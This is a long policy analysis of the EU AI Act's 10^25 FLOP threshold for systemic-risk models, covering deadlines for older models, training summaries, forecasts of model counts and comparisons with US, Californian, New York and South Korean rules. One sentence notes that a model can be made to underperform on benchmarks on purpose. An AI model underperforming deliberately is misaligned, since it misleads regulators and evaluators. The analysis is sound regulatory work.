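The Commission applies Article 111(3) to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". If any version from a pre-training run was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply for all its later versions from that run. The article does not mention later versions, so their inclusion is based on the Commission's non-binding Guidelines.

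Three hypothetical cases show how the rule works. In each, a Canadian company began selling Model A in the EU in March 2025. Model A took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

**An old model updated in 2026.** In April 2026 the company trains Model A with a further 8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, bringing its total to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and sells the result as "A 2". A 2 still counts as Model A, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. The extra training exceeds a third of the original compute, but the one-third criterion applies only when someone else modifies a model. If a German company had obtained Model A's parameters and done the same training, it would have become the provider of a new systemic-risk model and would have had to notify the Commission in 2026.

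**A new product built on an old pre-training run.** The company finished a second large run, Model B, in June 2025, and in February 2026 it releases a coding agent based on it. If it had already sold a chatbot based on Model B in the EU in July 2025, the coding agent is a later version of an older model, and the company has until August 2027 to comply, about 18 months after the agent's release. If it kept Model B in-house until the coding agent was ready, Model B was a trained but unreleased model on 2 August 2025. The company then had to notify the Commission by 18 August 2025 and needs a complete set of documents in February 2026. Selling the chatbot only in the United States would not have given the company the later deadline.

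In January 2026 the company starts a fresh pre-training run for "A 3", using 10^26 FLOP. A 3 is a new model, although it shares Model A's name and much of its data. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating the run's compute, and the 2027 date does not apply.

The new run is harder to classify if it starts from Model A's parameters and continues pre-training on several times as much data. It fits the Commission's description of a large pre-training run because it builds general capabilities on a large amount of data, but it is also "subsequent development" of Model A. The earlier compute counts towards the total either way, but that does not determine which deadline applies. When the continuation is larger than the original run, calling it the foundational run seems more natural, and a cautious provider would notify.

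When obligations apply also depends on whether a distilled model is separate from its parent, which is an open question. If a small model distilled from Model B in 2026 is a version of Model B, it shares Model B's date. If it is a separate model, its provider must publish a training summary at release.

### Relief for older models

A provider of an older model may be unable to do in 2027 what the Act would have required during training. For instance, it may have collected web pages in 2022 without recording which sites had opted out of such use. The European Commission does not require such a provider to retrain the model or to apply unlearning, which means techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. This relief applies when the provider cannot undo what it did in the past, when some information about the training data is unavailable, or when retrieving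 that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify each gap in its copyright policy and its public summary of training content. According to the European Commission's answers on the summary, the provider must first make its best efforts to find the information. An entry stating that it did not keep records could therefore be acceptable, but a blank field would not be.

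The Commission's relief for older models concerns data and copyright, not the Article 55 duties, which apply in full to older systemic-risk models from August 2027. Providers should rarely have trouble determining an old model's training compute, because they can estimate it from the number of parameters and training tokens even if they have lost the chip logs.

### Notifying an older model before August 2027

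A model above the threshold that was released before 2 August 2025 does not need to be notified before August 2027, although the Act does not state this explicitly. Article 111(3) gives providers of these older models until 2027 to meet "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". Notification is one of those obligations, and the article makes no exception for it. The Commission's August 2025 deadline also covers only models to be released after that date. The argument for earlier notification is that Article 52 has applied since 2 August 2025 and the authorities cannot supervise models they do not know about.

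The exact notification deadline is less certain. Under Article 111(3), the provider must comply *by* 2 August 2027, which suggests that the notification is due by then. In its FAQ, the European Commission instead writes that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to older models. If the duty begins only on that day, the two-week notification period would end on 16 August 2027. A notification sent in July 2027 would meet either deadline.

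The long deadline makes it easier for a provider to get an older model out of the class through rebuttal, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used about four times the threshold amount of compute, in July 2024. In August 2025 Meta might have struggled to show that the model was well behind the most advanced models. By August 2027 the model will be three years old, and this should be easy to show unless later versions have kept pace. A provider that offers an older model only through an API could also withdraw it before the deadline, which Meta cannot do with copies that people have already downloaded.

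The Commission could designate an older model before August 2027, because Article 52(4) makes no exception for age. But Article 111(3) gives providers of older models until then to meet all their obligations under the Act, so the Article 55 duties would probably not bind the provider any sooner. Until that date, designation would do little more than add the model to the Commission's list.

A model can also cross the threshold after 2 August 2025. Suppose Model A had taken only 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the April 2026 update had added 4 × 10^24. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 would bring it into the systemic-risk class. One could argue that the extra time in Article 111(3) should not apply, because it was meant for dealing with past decisions and this provider chose to exceed the threshold when the rules were already in force. The Commission's words "throughout their entire lifecycle" support the opposite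 reading, and a provider that relied on them could hardly be fined for negligence.

### The incentive to extend old models

The lifecycle rule gives providers a reason to keep improving a model from before August 2025 rather than start a new pre-training run, which would bring the duties forward. This matters more now that post-training accounts for a growing share of compute and capability. In principle, a company could release a much stronger version of a 2025 model in early 2027 without a training summary, a notification or a systemic-risk assessment.

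In its April 2025 working paper, the Commission considered a rule under which a provider's own modifications could create a new model, according to Orrick's comparison of the two texts. Under that rule, a large enough update in 2026 would have ended the extra time. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, proposed judging whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed. That would have dealt with the loophole most directly, because the authorities want to know about versions that can do far more than their predecessors. However, a provider can measure changed behaviour only after training the new version, whereas it knows from the start which pre-training run it is building on.

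The incentive is limited in practice because it disappears in August 2027, and a company competing at the frontier cannot easily go two years without training a new model. OpenAI's summaries, discussed below, describe GPT-5.5 as a new model, not an extension of an old one. The rule probably matters more to companies behind the frontier, which can improve an older model for much less than the cost of training a new one.

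### Telling which run a product rests on

The deadline depends on the pre-training run, which companies often do not disclose and which outsiders may not be able to identify from a product's name and release date. A missing training summary can therefore mean either that the provider is breaking the law or that it has until 2027 to publish one.

This problem arose with the release of GPT-5, five days after the rules began to apply. By September 2025, Uuk was reporting concerns in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* about OpenAI's compliance. In December, Open Future complained that GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series had come out since 2 August without a meaningful summary, although all three companies had signed the Code of Practice. It suspected that they were delaying until fines became possible.

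Open Future assumes that these were new models. For GPT-5, it quotes the passage on training data from OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model at release. The passage lists broad kinds of data, such as public web pages and material from partners, but does not mention a pre-training run. It therefore does not show whether GPT-5 came from a new run or from one behind a product that OpenAI was already selling in the EU. If the run was new, OpenAI was late with its summary from the day of release. Otherwise, the summary is not due until August 2027.

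Once published, training-content summaries can help establish when a model was released and whether it was built from an earlier one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives 23 April 2026 as the date the model reached the EU market. OpenAI says it did not build the model by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier one. It collected web pages for the model until about December 2025, which is consistent with this claim but does not prove it, since a company could train an old model further on new pages. The first version of the summary is dated 29 July 2026, three months after release and four days before the Commission could impose fines.

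OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" but does not name them. A reader can infer that OpenAI counts GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 as two models, but cannot tell from that wording whether GPT-5.4, which OpenAI used to generate training data for GPT-5.5, is part of GPT-5.2 or a separate model.

The most thorough outside check was *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August 2026 by AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group. The group found 39 summaries and concluded that 20 models lacked one. It excluded models whose enforcement starts in 2027 but did not say how many there were. The total of 20 therefore depends on the group's own judgement of which models are old enough to exclude, made without access to training records.

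The group had the same difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which has a version called Luna, with a summary, and one called Sol, without. The researchers accepted that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol was based on Luna, but they plan to treat such versions as separate models in future because both are at the frontier. That is a reasonable policy for a transparency project, but the Commission's test is only whether the provider built both versions from the same large pre-training run. Even then, one summary is enough only if its contents are true of both versions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). If OpenAI trained Sol on other kinds of data, Sol would need its own summary.

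Google published a single document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, with different dates of market placement. Outsiders need those dates to apply Article 111(3). The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

The Commission's summary template has a field for a model's dependencies on earlier models, where a provider would name an older base model. But a provider that relies on the 2027 date does not have to publish a summary yet, so this information is missing for the models where it would be most useful. The AI Office has been able to demand it since August 2026. The Commission could also ask any provider relying on the later date to say so publicly and name the version that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

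## 2025 and 2026: does 10^25 still pick out the most advanced models?

In December 2023 the threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered GPT-4, probably Gemini and perhaps one or two other models. By the middle of 2025 it covered at least 33. Nearly all the leading models exceed it, but so does a much larger group of less advanced models. A few models below the threshold have also come close to the frontier.

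### Counts up to mid-2025

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the research group Epoch AI estimates it. Its staff reviewed the releases of seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs. They then searched leaderboards for models from other developers that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Where a company had disclosed a model's parameter count and training tokens, or the chips and time used to train it, they calculated the compute. Otherwise they mostly inferred it from benchmark scores. When they tested that method on models whose training compute they knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

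The list ends around mid-2025. It contains 33 models, with compute figures for 25 of them, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 belong on it. The largest figure is for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times the estimate for GPT-4. The only other figure above 10^26 is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch labels it speculative. Nine models fall between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

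The European Commission wrote in early 2025 that "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models. Epoch's list has twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, China's Huawei and France's Mistral. But the list is worldwide and includes models that may never have been on sale in the EU, as well as one that Meta was still training, so the Commission would have fewer than 33 models to deal with.

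### Forecasts and the largest runs

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the counts for future years. It estimated the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then distributed compute across other models in the historical pattern, with a few models near the largest run and most far below it. It counted only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and did not count fine-tuned versions separately from their base models.

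Two other forecasts concern the EU's own threshold. One is in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. The other is in the study of compute thresholds that Erben and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre.

| Forecast | Models counted | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2026 | | 10 | |
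| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| GovAI | Above 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 | | 306 |
| Erben and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 | | 2,007 |

The mid-2025 count of 33, or 55 with the doubtful cases, is near the bottom of the last range. By then Epoch had estimated training compute above 10^26 for only two models, and it had forecast ten by half a year later. The forecast could still be right, because eight models on the list have no estimate and companies often announce models months after training them. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. That fits steady growth, but not the thousands at the top of the range.

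The size of the largest training runs in 2026 mostly has to be inferred. In Epoch's middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3, released in February 2025, that gives about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year later and about 7.5 × 10^27 by December 2026, which is 750 times the EU threshold. This estimate may well be too high, because Grok-3 was far ahead of most of its rivals in compute, but even a run a tenth as large would be 75 times the threshold.

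### What the Joint Research Centre's experts advised

Erben and colleagues considered two possible aims for the threshold before deciding where to set it. If it is meant to cover every model with a certain level of ability, it has to fall over time, because better methods reach that level with less compute. If it is meant to help regulators see what the newest models can do, it has to rise with them. They favour the second aim and recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

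The paper therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. It argued that 10^25 would cover too many models for the authorities to examine properly, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. Staffing figures support the concern about capacity. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each model on Epoch's list, without counting the work on the companies' safety documents.

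Epoch's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 would meet the target of 10 to 20 models only briefly. It would have covered two models with known estimates in mid-2025, and on Epoch's middle forecast it would cover about ten at the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. The authors expected this and wanted the authorities to review the number twice a year. Compute is growing four- to fivefold annually, so even a threshold that has to last only six months must allow for a doubling.

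They considered three ways of keeping it current:

- **A formula.** The threshold could sit at a tenth of the largest known run. Grok-3 would have put it at 4.6 × 10^25, less than half of what the study recommends. A leading company could also influence a rival's duties by choosing when to disclose a large run.
- **Fixed reviews.** These give companies notice, but a company could time its training around them, and a sudden technical advance might come just after one.
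- **Continuous assessment by an expert body.** This responds fastest and builds up expertise inside the regulator. Companies would find it harder to plan.

The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, but its detailed discussion leans towards continuous assessment. The two could be combined if the expert body also published a projected range for the threshold, which the study suggests. Training runs take two to six months, so a company needs some idea of what the threshold will be when its run ends.

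The paper recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort. An efficient new model might deserve attention at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a threshold at that level would also cover hundreds of older, weaker models. The paper recommends using designation for the efficient models instead.

### Why compute and capability drift apart

More compute still produces better models; otherwise, Epoch's method of inferring compute from test scores would not work at all. But training methods keep changing, as Google objected in 2023, and each change alters how capable a model can be for a given amount of compute.

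DeepSeek is the best-documented case. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 describes a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion parameters active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, is built on V3. If the training added to V3 made up a fifth of R1's total, as Erben and colleagues estimated, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Epoch AI's (2026) review of the previous year cites R1 as an example of Chinese open models closing in on US frontier models that were only months old.

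Epoch's check of its own method provides weaker evidence of the same kind. A Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP scored as the researchers would expect of one trained with 2.0 × 10^25. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, scored like a model at 1.5 × 10^25. Both models were below the threshold but had scores expected of models above it. The gap for Qwen is smaller than the method's average error, so it could be noise, but Llama's is more than threefold.

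Inferring training compute from a model's performance can easily mislead, as with Inflection-2.5, from the US company Inflection. The company reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch listed the model at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2, whose reported total was 10^25. That assumes Inflection had not found a more efficient way to train in the meantime, but the drift consists of such efficiency gains.

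Reinforcement learning may further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Epoch credits reasoning models with much of the progress on leading benchmarks in 2025, and developers make these models largely by further training a finished base model. Erben and colleagues warned that regulation by compute would stop working altogether if developers could keep improving old base models with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in their data, which ran to 2024. R1 looks like an early case, since its later training took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP on the figures above. The problem may shrink if developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning, because that compute counts towards the total.

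The threshold may also miss capable small models from leading companies. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 because of their size, and puts the larger o3 above it. In OpenAI's tests from April 2025, o4-mini solved 92.7% of that year's AIME, a US school mathematics contest, and o3 solved 88.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 83.3% and o4-mini 81.4%. If Epoch is right, the threshold separates two models with similar scores on these tests. The exclusion for distillation in the compute count makes such pairs more likely.

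A model can also improve without further training if it does more computation when someone uses it, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Suppose a company has its model write 64 answers to each question and uses a checking program to pick one. Answering each question takes about 64 times as much computation and the results improve, but the training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate this kind of computation, concludes that the EU threshold does not address it.

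Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, cited in the same study, list four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model is run. The Commission's counting rules make reusing and enlarging models less effective, because a provider must count the compute used to train any existing weights it builds on. Fine-tuning a small model can still keep a provider below the threshold, since the small model starts from a low total. Compute used when the model is run is not counted at all.

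A provider that sells a chatbot or an API usually sets the reasoning limits itself, and it can raise them after release without further training. This weakens Erben and colleagues' argument that the omission is acceptable because downstream businesses decide how long a model reasons.

According to work cited by Erben and colleagues, developers mostly use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to train the same model with less compute. Despite these examples, the best models therefore still tend to be far above 10^25, and the efficient ones tend to trail them by some months.

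### A fixed number and a moving definition

The legal standard of "the most advanced" models rises with the frontier, but the presumption threshold stays at 10^25. As a result, more models each year cross the threshold without meeting the standard it is meant to indicate.

If that standard meant the top 20, then under GovAI's forecast between 83 and 286 models would be above the threshold but outside the top 20 by the end of 2028. Their providers would all have to notify the Commission, which might have to answer a rebuttal for each model.

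The Commission could receive dozens of notifications for older models in the summer of 2027, because almost all the models on Epoch's list were released before 2 August 2025. Many of them would have a strong case for leaving the systemic-risk class.

The Act relies on designation to cover capable models below the threshold, such as R1. Compute matters much less in designation because, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out, only one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concerns it. However, the Commission has to find such models itself.

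The two errors have different consequences. A company with an unremarkable model above the threshold has to pay for evaluations and paperwork until the Commission releases it from those obligations. When a capable model falls below the threshold, the authorities get no early warning.

### Proposals for change

France was the first government known to have asked for a revision. In January 2025, it asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators before the rules took effect that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on domestic companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

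Epoch's figures help explain the French interest in a higher threshold. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 with 2.1 × 10^25, so the presumption would no longer cover either model if the threshold were 10^26. No German company is on Epoch's list.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of rebuttals, but the Commission would also be notified of fewer models. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP could still match the most advanced models and qualify as having systemic risk, but under the Guidelines its provider would no longer have to notify if the threshold were above that level. A higher threshold is safer if the Commission also monitors models just below it.

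Critics of compute as a measure would add tests of capability. The Canadian developer Cohere argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute is a poor guide to capability and a worse one to risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects that using a single number departs from the technology-neutral approach in the rest of the Act. The stakeholder statement *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposes a capability test alongside compute.

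Erben and colleagues note that benchmark scores change with the wording of the prompt, that most benchmarks cover a narrow field, and that a developer can make its model underperform on purpose. Combining many benchmarks into one score would reduce the first two problems, but even a combined score is not available before the model is trained.

That last difficulty matters less if benchmarks decide only which models leave the class. The Commission could keep 10^25 as the trigger for notification and publish benchmark scores below which it would normally accept that a model is behind the frontier. The South Korean company from the earlier example, with its 2 × 10^25 FLOP model, would then know in advance how far behind it had to be. The Commission would have to update these cutoffs often, and check the results itself when a company had a reason to score badly.

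The threshold could instead be based on training cost. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about USD 7 million, far below the "tens of millions" of euros that the Commission quotes. Part of the gap probably comes from what each figure includes, since salaries and failed experiments can cost as much as the final run. Erben and colleagues think a cost threshold is feasible but see little advantage in it. Compute gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so on their figures the same run would have cost under USD 4 million by 2026, and a threshold in euros would also need regular updates.

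An entity-based rule would attach the duties to companies, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research in a year. It would avoid arguments about where one model ends and another begins. Erben and colleagues describe this problem as a growing weakness of "model-focused" regulation, although their recommendations still regulate by model. The rule would automatically cover a frontier company's small distilled models, but not a newcomer with an efficient model and a small budget. The EU could not make this change by delegated act, because Article 51 classifies models. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

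There are also reasons to keep the threshold at 10^25. Companies have planned around it since 2023, and Bertuzzi's April 2026 report presents the question as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. A low threshold gives the authorities information about more models. The Act also lets providers contest the classification of models that the threshold wrongly captures, and lets the Commission designate models that it misses. How well this works depends on how quickly the Commission answers rebuttals and how readily it designates models.

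### The power to change the threshold

Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act when necessary. The European Commission's online text of the provision gives two examples of relevant developments, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Algorithmic improvements let a smaller training run match an older, larger one, which suggests lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware suggests raising it, because larger runs become affordable and the most advanced models use more compute.

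The Commission's stated purpose for the threshold favours raising it. In its early 2025 answers, the Commission says an update would ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It says it could change the value, add further thresholds or do both.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. They cannot amend the act, which takes effect if neither objects.

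No such act had been published by early December 2026, even in draft, so there is no official replacement figure. The Commission's text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25 and marks no amendment to Article 51. The Digital Omnibus could have changed the threshold, but Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law. The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update to the threshold at the AI Board's meeting of 18 September 2025.

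The Commission's internal list of priorities from February 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The regulation on enforcement procedures, which the Commission adopted in July, was at the top of the list. The Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, so a new compute threshold seems more likely than new benchmarks. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

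The Commission has reason to decide soon, because providers of the older models must comply by 2 August 2027. If it adopted a delegated act by the end of January 2027, even the full six months for objections would end before that date. An act adopted in the spring might come too late to spare those providers a notification.

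## 2023 to 2026: rebuttable presumptions and fixed triggers compared

The EU's threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the stricter class, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. A fixed trigger covers every model above the threshold, even if the developer argues that its model is harmless, and the authority cannot add a dangerous model below the threshold until lawmakers change it.

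The United States, California, New York and South Korea have all used a computation threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Few of these rules depend on computation alone, as some also set a condition such as the company's revenue.

### The US executive order and the idea of a filter

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the federal government of current or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the models' weights and share red-teaming results. The order had no revenue or cost condition and gave companies no procedure for contesting whether it covered them.

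For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order lowered the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it without anyone having to decide whether the model was general-purpose. A fixed trigger can therefore catch a small specialised model if its drafters anticipated that kind of model.

The Secretary of Commerce could update these figures without a vote in Congress. But a president can revoke a predecessor's order, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025.

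The fullest defence of such figures from that period is *Training Compute Thresholds*, the May 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI. They argued that training compute was the best measure available for a first sorting of models. It tracks capability, is easy to calculate, and can be estimated before training starts. A cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive.

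Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use the compute threshold as an "initial filter". In their view, crossing it should alert the authorities to a model and make the company spend money on understanding the risks. Precautionary safety measures could also start at the threshold, as long as the company could later drop them if they proved unnecessary. The final choice of safeguards should depend on better evidence, such as capability evaluations. They found both the US order and the AI Act mostly consistent with this approach.

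Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to count only pre-training compute has become harder to defend. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute and that measuring again after every round would be impractical. DeepSeek-R1, released eight months later, used perhaps a fifth of its compute after pre-training. Their paper also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. California, New York and the EU all count compute from later training.

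### California

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A version of the bill on LegiPlex has a provision loosely similar to the EU's rebuttal. It would have let a developer determine, before training began, that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", whereas the AI Act leaves the comparable decision to the Commission.

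The successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has no such exemption. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law applies to a developer from the start of training if it intends to exceed that threshold.

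Every such developer must publish basic facts about a model when it releases it, such as its intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above USD 500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

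Legislators added the revenue condition late. In July 2025 they set it at USD 100 million to avoid over-burdening small start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the final law raised it to USD 500 million. The civil penalty of up to USD 1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking that penalty.

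SB 53 has no procedure for exempting a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations or for covering a dangerous one trained with fewer. The legislature acknowledged the second gap in its findings, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change the threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test would do poorly on all three criteria.

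### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version covered models above 10^26 operations whose training compute cost more than USD 100 million, and developers that had spent more than USD 100 million in total on such training, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained using a frontier model to have similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than USD 5 million, according to an article on JD Supra.

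Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the revenue figure, and drops the cost test and the distillation clause. The maximum fines fell from USD 10 million to USD 1 million for a first violation and from USD 30 million to USD 3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

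The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the state's enforcement costs. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research. The enforcing office can add reporting requirements by regulation but can only recommend changes to the act itself, in annual reports from 2028.

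The dropped distillation clause was the only rule in these laws that expressly covered small models that get their abilities from large ones. The EU can cover such models only by designating them, and New York now has no way to cover them.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), its safety duties for the most powerful systems apply only if a system was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's fundamental rights. The government took the compute figure partly from the United States, where the federal order that introduced it had lapsed a year earlier.

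Two of these conditions call for judgement, and the developer makes the first assessment. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a developer has three months after determining that a system qualifies to send its safety documents to the science ministry. A developer that considers its model ordinary doesn't have to file anything, though the ministry may disagree. In the EU, the provider of an equally ordinary model above the threshold must notify the Commission, and can avoid the systemic-risk classification only by persuading the Commission that the model doesn't pose such risk.

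A covered developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, update its risk assessments every quarter and report safety incidents within 24 hours. Fines under the act cannot exceed KRW 30 million (roughly USD 20,000), and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year.

In September 2025 the South Korean government believed that no model in the world had yet reached 10^26 FLOP (Asia Business Daily), but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI had released seven months earlier, was well above that figure. Even a fixed threshold gives a clear answer only if the authority knows how much compute was used to train a model.

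The Korean rules may still change. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked the ministry to postpone a draft notice on how companies should carry out the safety duties. It wanted the government to finish revising the act first.

| | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In application; fines possible since August 2026 | Revoked January 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In effect since January 2026; grace period for fines |
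| Figure | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for biological sequence models | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | 10^26 or more |
| What counts | Compute that contributes to capabilities, including private synthetic data | Operations used in training | Original run, later training and other material modifications | Same as California | Cumulative training compute |
| Other conditions | None | None | Revenue above USD 500 million for the heavier duties | Same as California | State-of-the-art technology and wide potential impact |
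| Main duties | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Notification, red-team results, report on security | Release report and incident reports; safety framework if large | Same as California, plus disclosure statement if large | Risk management, incident reports, documents to the ministry |
| Way out above the figure | Rebuttal | None | None | University research only | Failing either of the other conditions |
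| Way in below it | Designation | None | None | None | None |
| Who can change the figure | Commission, by delegated act | Secretary of Commerce | Legislature | Legislature | Government, by decree |

### Certainty

With a fixed trigger, a developer can calculate in advance whether a planned training run will exceed the threshold, and officials have no discretion to change the result. A provider under the EU AI Act can do the same calculation, but it cannot know whether a rebuttal will succeed, and a provider below the threshold may still be designated.

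This certainty depends on the counting rules, which are much less detailed in the American laws. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data. Under the Commission's Guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a Californian court might put the total at 8 × 10^25, and the company would have no obligations under the law. Under a fixed trigger, this dispute alone decides whether the law applies, because the company cannot also argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities.

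The American text counts integer as well as floating-point operations, whereas Article 51(2) of the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Developers rarely train in integer arithmetic today, but one that did could argue that its integer operations do not count toward the EU total.

### Who bears the cost of errors

A fixed trigger takes little work to administer. California has no rebuttals to review, while the Commission may receive dozens in the summer of 2027. But companies wrongly included by a fixed trigger have to comply for as long as the rule stands.

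That matters more when the duties are heavier. A small Californian developer above 10^26 operations mainly has to publish a page of facts with each release and report serious incidents, so arguing for an exemption would take more work than complying. The Article 55 duties are far heavier, which gives a provider with a mediocre model good reason to seek an exemption. Exemptions are also more important in the EU because its lower threshold covers more mediocre models. Heim and Koessler's condition that companies should be able to drop unnecessary precautions also supports allowing them.

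Models that fall below a trigger but should be covered are harder to deal with under a fixed rule. Such a rule has no equivalent of designation, and a threshold low enough to include them would also cover many weak models.

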